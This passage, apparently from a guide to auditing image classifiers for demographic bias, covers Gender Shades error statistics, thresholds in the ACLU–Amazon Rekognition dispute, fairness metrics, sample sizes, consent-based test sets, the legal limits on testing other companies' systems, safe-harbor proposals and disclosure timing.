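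Leaving out undetected faces can make a service look more accurate. Suppose it fails to detect 20 of 271 women and misgenders 85 of the other 251. Its error rate is 33.9% if the undetected faces are ignored and 38.7% if they count as failures. Both figures are useful because a missed face and a wrong gender cause different problems, but a tester should also report the number of undetected faces in each group. That number may itself reveal a bias, since IBM's face detector missed Black faces about four times as often as Northeast Asian ones in the earlier test with generated faces.

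### How precise the results are

Another 271 darker-skinned women would not have produced exactly 94 errors. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the underlying error rate. If testers repeated the whole study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. For an error rate p measured on n people, the usual approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For IBM's classifier on darker-skinned women, p is 0.347 and n is 271, so the standard error is 0.029 and the margin is 5.7 percentage points. The interval for the error rate runs from 29.0% to 40.4%, so even at the low end the classifier is wrong about more than one woman in four.

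The formula fails for lighter-skinned men because IBM's 0.3% is a single error among 385 men, which would put the lower end of the interval below zero. An exact calculation gives a range from about 0.01% to 1.4%. This makes the ratio between groups very uncertain: IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women was 133 times its rate for lighter-skinned men, but one more error on a lighter-skinned man would have cut that to 67 times. The gap between the two rates would have fallen only from 34.4 percentage points to 34.2, so the gap is the better number to report when one group has almost no errors. Microsoft made no errors on lighter-skinned men, and the rule of three puts the upper limit on its true error rate for them at about 0.8%.

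These intervals account only for chance variation in a random sample, but the parliamentarians are not a random sample of the people whose photographs customers will send. The test photographs are formal portraits of adults looking at the camera in good light. Buolamwini and Gebru call the sample optimistic and expect more errors on everyday photographs.

### Photo quality and the South African portraits

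Almost all the lighter-skinned people in the set came from Europe and almost all the darker-skinned people from Africa. The European portraits also tended to be sharper and to vary less in pose. A classifier that made more errors on blurred pictures, but was unaffected by skin tone, could have produced some of the same gap in error rates.

The portraits from South Africa's parliament could be used to check whether image quality explained the difference in error rates between skin-tone groups. They were the most consistent in pose and lighting, and their resolution was comparable to that of the European portraits. Of the parliament's 437 members, 346 were darker-skinned and 91 were lighter-skinned.

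| Error rate, South Africa only | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women (about 154) | 23.8% | 36.0% | 33.1% |
| Darker men (about 192) | 0.0% | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| Lighter women (about 27) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lighter men (about 64) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The error rates for darker-skinned women hardly changed, so differences between countries' photographs cannot explain most of the gap. The zeros in the row for lighter-skinned women are weak evidence of a very low error rate, because they come from only 27 women. If IBM's true error rate for them were 7.1%, as in the full set, its classifier would still have a 14% chance of making no errors. But if the rate were as high as for darker-skinned women, the chance would be about 1 in 50,000.

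Error rates for darker-skinned men did fall when only the South African photographs were counted, from 12.0% to 5.7% for IBM and from 6.0% to zero for Microsoft. Poorer photographs from Rwanda and Senegal may therefore account for some of the errors on men, though people in the three countries also differ in other ways.

The check does not prove that skin colour itself causes the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting as a man or a woman that were rare in the companies' training data. For instance, a classifier that had learned to associate long hair with women might misclassify women with short hair, whatever their skin type. Testing with matched images that differ only in skin colour could separate these explanations and help a company choose the right fix.

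### Deciding who belongs to which group

The researchers used skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and change over time, and because people within one category can have very different skin. A test set of lighter-skinned Black Americans would reveal little about how well a classifier works on darker-skinned ones. But skin type leaves out hair texture and face shape, and people who face discrimination usually face it as members of a racial group. Testers who can collect both skin type and race should do so.

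The Fitzpatrick scale has its own weaknesses. Dermatologists use it to describe how skin reacts to the sun, and three of its six types can apply to people perceived as white, which leaves only three for most of the world. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, had three non-experts label face images on the scale. The labellers could hardly tell types III and IV apart, so the researchers merged them. *Gender Shades* divides lighter from darker skin between those two types. Its results are less exposed to this problem because a dermatologist set the final labels and the choice of countries left fewer people near the boundary.

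Random mistakes in group labels usually make the gap in error rates between groups look smaller. Suppose the true error rates are 35% for one group and 7% for another, and one in ten people labeled as belonging to each group belongs to the other. The measured rates would be 32.2% and 9.8%, so the gap would shrink from 28 points to about 22.

The Monk scale, a newer alternative, has ten shades, but Lafargue and colleagues think so many shades make it hard to separate groups. A computer can also calculate skin tone directly from a photograph. The individual typology angle (ITA) uses the skin's lightness, L\*, and a number for how yellow or blue it is, b\*:

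ITA = arctan((L\* − 50)/b\*) × 180/π

Skin with an L\* of 60 and a b\* of 15 has an individual typology angle (ITA) of about 34 degrees. If the same person steps into the shade and L\* falls to 50, the angle falls to zero. ITA therefore depends as much on the photograph as on the person, and one value can correspond to several Fitzpatrick types. It can be useful for testing whether a classifier fails on dark pictures, but it is a poor way to assign people to groups.

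For very large collections, testers sometimes use software to guess people's race, age or gender. *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis* (2025) argues that the resulting evaluation can be trusted only if these guesses are reliable and reproducible. Using labelling software is especially risky when it has the same weaknesses as the classifier under test. If both mistake the same women for men, the audit counts the classifier's answers as correct.

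The three services labelled gender only as "male" or "female", and none of their documentation explained whether this meant sex or gender identity. Buolamwini and Gebru used the same two labels, based on how they perceived each person, and acknowledge that this leaves out transgender people. Their error rates therefore measure how often the services' results differed from the researchers' labels. Those labels probably come close to how the parliamentarians would describe themselves, since their names and titles are known, but the same would not be true for strangers' photographs from the web.

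### How the threshold decides the result

A gender classifier also uses a threshold, to turn a score into one of two labels. Face++ misclassified about 93 darker-skinned women but only two darker-skinned men. A service with such lopsided errors could move its threshold to label more faces female, which would reduce errors for women but increase them for men. Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label. IBM also returned a confidence score, but none of the three services let customers adjust the threshold.

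IBM's confidence scores were near 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A customer who discarded every answer scored below 0.9, for example, would probably have seen fewer errors, but would have been left without an answer for many more darker-skinned women than lighter-skinned men.

The best-known dispute about thresholds concerns face matching, which is a different task from labelling. In July 2018, in a test that cost $12.33, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition to search 25,000 arrest photographs for the faces of all 535 members of Congress, leaving the similarity threshold at the default of 80%. The service falsely matched 28 members with people who had been arrested (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*).

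Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. Gizmodo mistook the 40% figure for an error rate. If 11 of the 28 false matches (39%) were of members of colour, who numbered about 107, the service falsely matched roughly 10% of them and 4% of the other members. A difference that large would arise by chance only once or twice in a hundred tests.

Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (Wood, 2018) called an 80% confidence threshold good for general use but not for public safety. However, Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) reported that an Amazon spokesperson gave 95% as the minimum for police work. Amazon also reran the test at its recommended 99% threshold, with a collection of faces about 30 times as large,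 and got no false matches.

The ACLU answered that the 80% threshold was Amazon's default, and that the service never asked customers what they were using it for. At the time, Amazon's website also showed 80% in an example of verifying users by their faces, according to the ACLU's *Members of Congress Demand Meeting With Amazon CEO*.

Both sides may be right, because they tested different things. The ACLU used the default settings, while Amazon used the higher threshold it recommends to customers. Neither result shows how many police forces followed that recommendation. Raising the threshold usually causes more true matches to be missed, and Amazon's finding of zero false matches doesn't show how many. The ACLU's test couldn't show this either, because the ACLU was checking for false matches and didn't search for people known to be in the collection.

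Amazon also objected that the mugshot collection was itself skewed. Each search compares one face with the entire collection, so the ACLU's test involved more than 13 million comparisons, and its 28 false matches come to about two per million. If people are most often confused with others of their own race, a group that makes up more of the collection will have more false matches, even if the software compares faces from every group equally accurately. The ACLU's gap may therefore reflect the collection as well as the software. But police do search mugshot collections, and a false match is just as harmful to the person matched if the collection caused it.

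Researchers can also make a system look fairer by giving each group its own threshold. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports results with such thresholds for comparison with older work, but strongly discourages the practice because it makes results look too good. ISO/IEC 19795-10, the international standard for measuring differences between groups, recommends one threshold for everyone. This is closer to how products work, since a service usually doesn't know a face's group before it answers. For an image labeller, a tester should report results by group at the default threshold, at any threshold the company recommends, and at one or two others.

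### Why fairness measures disagree

Once a tester has an error rate for each group, it is tempting to reduce them to one number. The choice of number can decide which product looks fairest. Suppose three content filters wrongly flag harmless pictures of four groups at these rates:

| | Filter X | Filter Y | Filter Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1% | 1% | 6% |
| Group 2 | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| Group 3 | 1% | 5% | 7% |
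| Group 4 | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Error gap (points) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Worst rate ÷ best rate | 5 | 5 | 1.3 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Average | 2% | 4% | 6.75% |

The error gap and the ratio do not distinguish X from Y, although X treats one group badly and Y treats three badly. For this reason, Elobaid, Ramoly and colleagues (2024) criticise measures that use only the best and worst groups. The Gini coefficient uses every group. It is the average difference between all pairs of groups, including each group paired with itself, divided by twice the average rate. But it makes Y look fairer than X because Y's average rate, which is in the denominator, is higher. Z looks fairest on all three measures, yet every group would be better off with X.

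The gap and the ratio can also rank two filters differently. If one filter has error rates of 2% and 4% for two groups and another has 5% and 8%, the first has the smaller gap but the second has the smaller ratio. Ratios can also change a lot when low rates change slightly. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), a study of face matching, found that the highest group's false match rate was 8.7 times the lowest group's. The ratio rose to 15.7 when the researchers used a different cut-off for duplicate photographs.

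The disagreement becomes a practical problem when a laboratory has to certify a product as fair. In *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*, the testing company Fime compared 19 fairness measures for face matching and found that they can lead to different conclusions, and that the best one depends on the type of bias. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, concludes that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias.

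The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in, runs a certification programme that covers only one kind of error. According to its *Bias in biometrics*, the programme tests how often identity checks wrongly reject people, by skin tone, age and gender. A product could pass this part of the test and still accept impostors far more often for some groups. In the study of forensic face comparison, one system's false match rate for women was 2.5 times the rate for men, which a test of wrongful rejections would not detect.

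Some of the evidence that fairness measures disagree is weak. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes an index of how much these measures conflict and reports values of about 1.1, which the paper calls substantial. But the study groups people by the first letter of their names, and all three measures in the results table rank the groups in the same order, with A best and D worst. The index for that table is 0.91 if accuracy is left as it is, and 0.02 if accuracy is first converted to an error rate. Much of the reported conflict may arise only because higher values are better for accuracy but worse for error rates.

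The purpose of a test can also change the ranking. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that estimates age from faces, and Singal (2026) notes in *NIST age estimation results* that the products' ranking changes with the ages, demographics, image resolution and threshold considered. A tester should therefore choose one main measure before seeing the results, explain why it suits the product, and publish every group's error rates with the number of people behind them, so that readers can calculate other measures.

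### How many people a test needs

The number depends on the size of the gap that the tester wants to be able to detect. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 5% of one group and 10% of another. With 50 people in each group, the tester would expect two or three errors against five, which could easily be chance. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

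Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For 5% and 10%, the calculation is

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

So the tester needs about 430 people in each group, and even then would miss the gap one time in five. Smaller gaps need far more people:

| Error rates | People needed in each group |
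|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | about 60 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 2% and 3% | about 3,800 |
| 0.5% and 1% | about 4,700 |

*Gender Shades* had around 300 people in each group, which was more than enough to detect the gaps it found, but it would often have missed a gap between an error rate of 5% in one group and 10% in another. A study of the same design that compared all four groups with one another would make six comparisons. With the Bonferroni correction, it would need about 670 people in each group, or nearly 2,700 altogether, to detect that gap.

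The sample size in the formula is a number of people because photographs of the same person are not independent. With m photographs of each person and a correlation of r between errors on the same person's photographs, the tester needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many photographs as with one per person. For six photographs each and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 3.5, so each group needs about 1,500 photographs of 250 people instead of 430 photographs of 430 people. Taking more photographs of each person reduces the number of people needed, but less than proportionally.

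### Test sets built with consent

Finding enough people for a test set is harder if the tester asks their permission. The *Gender Shades* test set, since withdrawn, used portraits from public websites, and many other collections use pictures taken from the web without permission. Sony AI asked people's permission to use their images in the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) describe in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. About 45% of the images come from Africa and 41% from Asia and Oceania.

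The people pictured agreed to this use, received payment and can withdraw their images later without returning the money. Most supplied pictures of themselves and reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so nobody had to guess these from a face. The set also has labels for skin type, hair, lighting, camera, pose and visible body parts.

Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images for its test set and discarded almost two-thirds of them, mainly because of poor quality, faulty consent or copyright forms, or signs that the person who submitted the picture was not the person in it. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. In total, each image in the final set cost around $74, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. Paying more for images of people who were hard to find may also have attracted fraud. The suspicious images Sony removed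 were more likely to show older people and people with lighter skin.

The detailed labels helped the researchers look for causes. The face detector RetinaFace did worse on people who use "he" than on people who use "she", partly because of baldness. Three face-matching models were less accurate for people who use "she", which the researchers traced to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. They point out that a developer could respond by making the model handle different hairstyles better, without collecting more pictures of women.

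Across eight tasks, none of which was labelling, the models more often did best on younger people, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and worst on older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. The pattern varied by model. The detector RetinaFace did best on one group of women of Asian ancestry, while another detector, MTCNN, did best on one group of women of African ancestry.

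Xiang and colleagues also tested two general models on tasks closer to labelling. When CLIP chose among descriptions of people in pictures, it picked a gender-neutral one for 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of people who use "she", as though men were the default. It was also more likely to label a scene as rural when the person in it was of African or Asian ancestry. BLIP-2, which answers questions about images, sometimes answered a neutral question about someone's job with "prostitute", "drug dealer" or "thief". Both models are several years old, but the same tests can be run on newer ones.

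Another comparison shows how much an error rate can depend on the test set. Models that detect people in pictures were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but more accurate for people with lighter skin on FACET, an earlier collection. For one of the models, the number of visible body parts affected accuracy, and when the researchers looked only at pictures that showed most of the body, accuracy no longer differed significantly by skin tone. Two testers who each used only one collection could have reported opposite biases, each with a narrow confidence interval.

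FHIBE is still too small for very fine comparisons. Dividing it by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin type gives 1,234 groups, and half of them have nine images or fewer. If a classifier made no mistakes on nine independent images, its true error rate could still be as high as 28%. Leaving out ancestry gives 92 groups with a median of 42 images. When Xiang and colleagues compared the best- and worst-served groups, they used only groups with at least ten people and corrected for the number of comparisons.

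The pictures are also easier than many that a product will receive. People tend to be close to the camera and centred in the frame, and for many tasks the models did better on FHIBE than on images taken from the web. A company with a low error rate on FHIBE may find a higher one on its customers' photographs.

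## Legal and ethical limits on testing another company's system

To test an image classifier, an outsider usually has to open an account with the company that sells it and accept the company's terms of service. Some terms allow customers to test the product and publish the results, while others forbid one or both.

### What the terms forbid

Clarifai, one of the companies whose labels Joo and Kärkkäinen tested, forbids customers to "publicly disseminate information regarding the performance of the Services" or to use the services for competitive analysis. Its *Terms of Service* (2025) allow it to close any account at its sole discretion, and a customer whose account it has removed may not open another.

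In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested three companies' gender classifiers on photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of four groups. Clarifai's classifier was 19.1 percentage points less accurate on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The largest gaps for Microsoft and Amazon were half a point or less. Under Clarifai's current terms, a customer who repeated the test could not publish the company's new figure, and the same restriction would cover most of what an audit finds.

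The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms that stop individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments of a service. A university or charity that opens an account with the service in its own name may not have this protection.

Hive, which sells image moderation, lets customers use its service only for internal business purposes. Hive's *Terms of Use* (2025) forbid customers to disclose the service's output or submit personal data without written permission. They also forbid using scripts to open multiple accounts or send automated queries. Read literally, the ban on automated queries would prevent ordinary use of an API, so it is unclear how Hive applies it to paying customers. The personal data rule is a bigger obstacle to testing for bias, because photographs of identifiable people generally count as personal data.

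AWS's *Service Terms* (2026) let customers benchmark its services if they give AWS all the information needed to replicate the test and include that information in anything they publish. In return, AWS may test the customer's own products and publish the results.

Companies can enforce their terms by suspending accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended, without warning or justification, an artist who had been investigating whether the generator plagiarised existing pictures. Suspensions without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

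The researchers drew this evidence from their own and their colleagues' experience, and withheld most details to protect people's identities. It does not show how often testing leads to suspension, or how many people never started a test for fear of being suspended. But people who test OpenAI's or Anthropic's general-purpose models as image classifiers run the same risk.

### When breaking the terms is a crime

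The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and it also allows civil lawsuits. For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms of service counted as exceeding authorised access.

In *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers who wanted to test job sites for discrimination sued the US government. They planned to create fake employer and job-seeker profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited, and feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In March 2020 the federal district court in Washington, DC, ruled that breaking a public website's terms does not by itself violate the Act. Since the planned research would not be a crime under the Act, the court dismissed the case as moot and did not decide whether the Constitution protected the research. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

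The Supreme Court considered the same wording in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded authorised access, because a person does so by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by misusing information they are entitled to obtain.

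Customers who send photographs to a classifier's API are using a part of the system that the company has opened to them, so prosecution for an ordinary bias test seems unlikely after *Van Buren*. But the Court did not decide whether a contract or policy can put part of a system off limits, or whether only a technical barrier can.

Testers are in a weaker legal position if they continue after a company has expressly revoked their access. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook's computers after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. Neither *Sandvig* nor *Van Buren* prevents a company from closing a tester's account or suing for breach of contract.

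In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which connects businesses with outside security testers, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. For example, a person who measures error rates by skin tone is not looking for a security flaw. The policy also does not prevent civil claims. Longpre and colleagues cite OpenAI's allegation in a lawsuit that The New York Times' research into its model amounted to hacking.

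### The request for a copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one to let researchers bypass such locks to study bias in generative AI.

The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. The Register recognised the value of such research but concluded that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over their platforms rather than from Section 1201. An exemption would not, for example, stop a company from banning a researcher's account.

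The refusal matters little for a test that sends ordinary photographs to a labelling API, because the tester does not bypass anything. It leaves more uncertainty for a tester who tries to bypass a general-purpose model's safeguards to see how the model would answer without them.

### What EU law gives researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data, but only from very large platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request internal data from these companies to study systemic risks, including discrimination. For example, a researcher could ask how often a platform's filter limited the reach of harmless photographs of women, which uploading a few test pictures cannot show.

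Applicants for data access under the EU's Digital Services Act must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests, so most journalists and people who suspect a filter has treated them unfairly cannot apply. The Act also gives qualifying researchers access to data that large platforms show publicly, without the same approval process. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access.

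The Act does not give researchers a general right to create fake accounts or run their own experiments, and it does not cover a company that only sells a classifier to other businesses. The EU's AI Act lets authorities demand documents about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, tests of them, but it gives outside researchers no similar right. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, EU and OECD policy initiatives promote immunity for researchers who act within authorised disclosure frameworks. Such immunity is little help to researchers where no such framework exists.

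### Testing as an ordinary developer

*Gender Shades* avoided many of these problems because Buolamwini and Gebru tested APIs. They submitted their test portraits as an app developer might have, so they did not need fake accounts or special access. This is called a "carrier puppet" audit, because a real developer could unknowingly carry the model's bias into an app. In a "sock puppet" audit, by contrast, testers pose as end users, as the job-site researchers in *Sandvig* planned to do.

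This design also makes it easier to tell where an error comes from. If an API labels a woman "male", the fault lies in the company's service, not in another part of an app. Researchers can also compare companies' services directly by testing their APIs with the same method.

An API may behave differently from the finished product. An app's developer can hide certain labels, discard answers with low confidence scores, compress the picture or have a person review the result. The classifier's maker may also run a different version in its own app. *Gender Shades* showed that three services often misclassified darker-skinned women, but it did not measure how many people encountered those errors in an app. A tester can learn some of what users see by putting a small sample of the same photographs through a finished app by hand.

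The design also depends on companies continuing to offer public access. In September 2019 IBM, which *Gender Shades* had tested, removed facial recognition from its public API. Kairos, another face recognition company, put its services behind an expensive paywall after a later audit included it. Raji and colleagues accept that such steps rightly keep developers from using a flawed product. But business customers may still be using the product, which is then harder for outsiders to check.

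### Promises not to punish researchers

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two public commitments to people who test their systems in good faith. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue. The company would waive any terms that forbid the research, treat the access as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and make no claim under Section 1201. The second, a technical safe harbor, protects researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to suspend them, offer a transparent appeal, and restore accounts closed by mistake.

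In return, researchers could test only the systems covered by the policy, and would have to respect other people's privacy and report flaws promptly. They would usually keep vulnerability details confidential for up to 90 days. To help companies tell researchers from attackers, a university or non-profit could vouch for its own researchers and take responsibility for misuse of their accounts.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their systems in good faith. The strength of that protection depends on who decides what counts as good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves, so either company could have withdrawn protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it. Existing safe harbors also mainly covered conventional security flaws. After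 reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. A company's promise also cannot protect a researcher from criminal prosecution.

Progress since then has been limited. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found that no major developer of general-purpose models offered comprehensive protection. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether 13 developers disclosed their policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators, but not how protective those policies were. Microsoft, which sells several image classifiers, declined to take part in the index.

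In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms, and to support researchers if someone else pursues a claim against them. It covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so it may not protect a person who tests an app built on another firm's classifier. The announcement named no adopters. It mentions Anthropic and Uber as HackerOne customers, but adoption is optional for customers. Adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, which a tester can look for before starting.

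The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, also commits developers that accept it not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow set rules. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among those that have accepted it. But the chapter applies only to the most advanced general-purpose models and concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, so someone testing an ordinary image classifier can't rely on it for protection.

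Policies written for security research can also be a poor fit for measuring bias. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, researchers should do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. One successful attack can prove a security flaw, but measuring a difference in error rates between groups may require photographs of hundreds of people from each group.

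### The companies' case for limits

Privacy and users' time are good reasons to restrict fake accounts. In a test of a job site, real recruiters may spend time on applicants who do not exist, and scripts that collect profiles may collect information that people shared only with other users. These concerns do not apply to a tester who sends their own photographs to an API and receives only labels, though the people in the photographs still have an interest in how the tester uses their images.

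Preventing abuse is a stronger reason to monitor API customers. Someone trying to get explicit pictures past a content filter may send much the same borderline images as a researcher looking for false positives. A competitor could also submit millions of photographs and train its own model on the labels. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a technical safe harbor must separate researchers from such users without great expense. They argue this is possible because protection would depend on how a person behaved, which a company could review after a suspension.

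Computing cost is a weak reason for a company to object to outside testing, because customers normally pay for their queries. But reviewing researchers' applications and appeals takes staff time, and Longpre and colleagues suggest that a backlog may explain why some applicants never hear back.

Companies also worry about misleading tests, as Amazon did when it objected to the threshold the ACLU used. AWS's replication rule is a reasonable response, because if a tester publishes the threshold and method, anyone, including the company, can show how the result changes with different settings. Clarifai's ban on publishing performance information prevents testers from publishing sound results as well as misleading ones.

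### The people in the test photographs

Both companies and the people photographed for bias tests can have an interest in limiting those tests. The tests need photographs of people from groups that existing collections often lack, and those people may not want to be included.

After *Gender Shades* exposed the weaknesses of IBM's gender classifier, the company built Diversity in Faces, a research collection of about a million face images released in 2019. IBM took the images from photographs that Flickr users had posted under Creative Commons licences. These licences let others reuse a photograph, but the person who grants the licence is often not the person in the picture. Raji and colleagues point out that neither the users nor the people pictured had agreed to join a facial recognition dataset.

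Illinois law requires companies to obtain written consent before collecting measurements of a person's face. Illinois residents whose photographs were in IBM's collection of face photographs sued IBM, as well as Amazon and Microsoft, which had downloaded the collection. In 2022 a federal judge ruled for Amazon and Microsoft because the relevant conduct had not taken place in Illinois. Testers can also be responsible for obtaining consent. AWS's *Biometric Notice and Consent Terms* (2024) list the Illinois law among the requirements that may apply to Rekognition customers, and AWS makes its customers responsible for obtaining any consent they need.

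Balancing a test set can put more of the privacy risk on the groups it is meant to help. Raji and colleagues drew their celebrity photographs from a collection that was 82% white and 7% Black. To include equal numbers from both groups, they had to use a larger share of the photographs of Black people, and they estimate that each of these was twice as likely to end up in the test set as a photograph of a white person. The celebrities had not agreed to this use, and the researchers had no practical way to ask them.

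Uploading test photographs can also give the company rights to use them. Clarifai and Hive may both use customers' images to improve their services, and anyone who tries Hive's public demonstration gives the company a permanent licence to use and publicly display what they upload. A person who agreed to appear in a university's test set may not have agreed to that, and withdrawing from the set later would not necessarily remove their picture from the company's systems. If the company trains on the test images, its classifier may also do better on them without improving on pictures of other people.

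### Why the *Gender Shades* photographs are no longer available

The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, no longer shares the *Gender Shades* test set. According to its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) now protects many of the face images. The regulation took effect in May 2018, three months after the study was published, and applies in Finland, Sweden and Iceland, three of the six countries whose parliaments supplied portraits.

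The GDPR allows some research on photographs without consent if it has another legal basis and safeguards, so a different team might have kept sharing the portraits under strict conditions. But once many people have copies of a dataset, its makers cannot ensure that everyone uses it lawfully or deletes a picture on request. Withdrawing the dataset also makes it harder for companies to train on the images.

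The organisation instead released the original responses from the companies' APIs. Readers can use these to check the study's calculations, perhaps including how many faces each service failed to detect. They cannot check whether a portrait was blurred or a skin-type label was wrong, or run the same photographs through a newer classifier. Someone could collect portraits from the same parliaments again, but many members will have changed since 2017, and the new collection would raise the same legal questions.

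### What a tester can use instead

A set of photographs taken with consent, such as Sony's FHIBE, gives other researchers the best chance to repeat a test. The consent has to cover sending the photographs to outside companies, and the tester should choose services that do not keep them or train on them. Building such a set is expensive, so a small team will usually do better to use an existing one and add photographs only for groups or situations it lacks.

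Synthetic faces are easier to share because no real person has to appear in the published test set. They work better for matched tests than for measuring how often a product fails on its customers' pictures. Consent can still be a problem if the generator learned from photographs of people who never agreed.

A tester who used photographs that cannot be shared can still publish the classifier's outputs, with each person's group, the correct label, the date and the threshold. The tester should remove names and links to the original pictures, and combine very small groups if the details could identify someone. This may not satisfy AWS's demand for everything needed to replicate a test, so testers should settle this with AWS before running one.

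A university could also keep the photographs and rerun the test for other researchers without giving them copies. According to Longpre and colleagues, the University of Michigan has played a similar role for Meta's social media data, as a trusted intermediary between the company and independent researchers.

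## Reporting a finding to the company and the public

Someone who finds a bias in a company's classifier must decide whether to tell the company or the public first. Security researchers usually tell the company, give it a deadline to respond, and then publish. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gives the company a chance to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. Buolamwini and Gebru followed a similar procedure with *Gender Shades*, and their timetable shows how well it suits reporting a bias.

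### The *Gender Shades* timetable

The researchers finished testing in May 2017. In December they sent the paper to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ with the company names removed, to protect the other companies' privacy, and told them when the results would become public.

| Date | Event | Days after notice |
|---|---|---|
| December 19, 2017 | The three companies receive the paper | 0 |
| February 9, 2018 | The New York Times reports the results, with the companies named | 52 |
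| February 23, 2018 | IBM releases a new version | 66 |
| February 24, 2018 | Buolamwini presents the paper at a conference, with IBM's updated results | 67 |
| June 26, 2018 | Microsoft releases a new version | 189 |
| June 27, 2018 | Face++ releases a new version | 190 |

None of the companies had released a new version when the newspaper article appeared. Even a 90-day deadline, which is common in security, would have expired on March 19, when only IBM had finished its update. IBM is unlikely to have built a new classifier in the two weeks after the article, so it probably started earlier, either because of the private notice or for its own reasons. The dates do not show whether Microsoft and Face++ were responding to the notice or to the publicity.

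The wait was still useful because Buolamwini could present IBM's response along with the original fault, and each company could point out mistakes before the public saw the results. The ACLU and Amazon argued about thresholds only after the ACLU had published. If Amazon had raised its objection beforehand, the ACLU could have reported results at both the 80% and 99% thresholds.

### Where the comparison with security fails

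Delaying publication of a security flaw protects users because attackers have to know about the flaw to exploit it. A biased classifier harms people without an attacker, so keeping the finding private doesn't prevent the harm. Suppose a photo service puts an insulting label on one in 20,000 pictures of some group, and users upload a million pictures of that group a day. During a 90-day wait, the service would put insulting labels on 4,500 more pictures.

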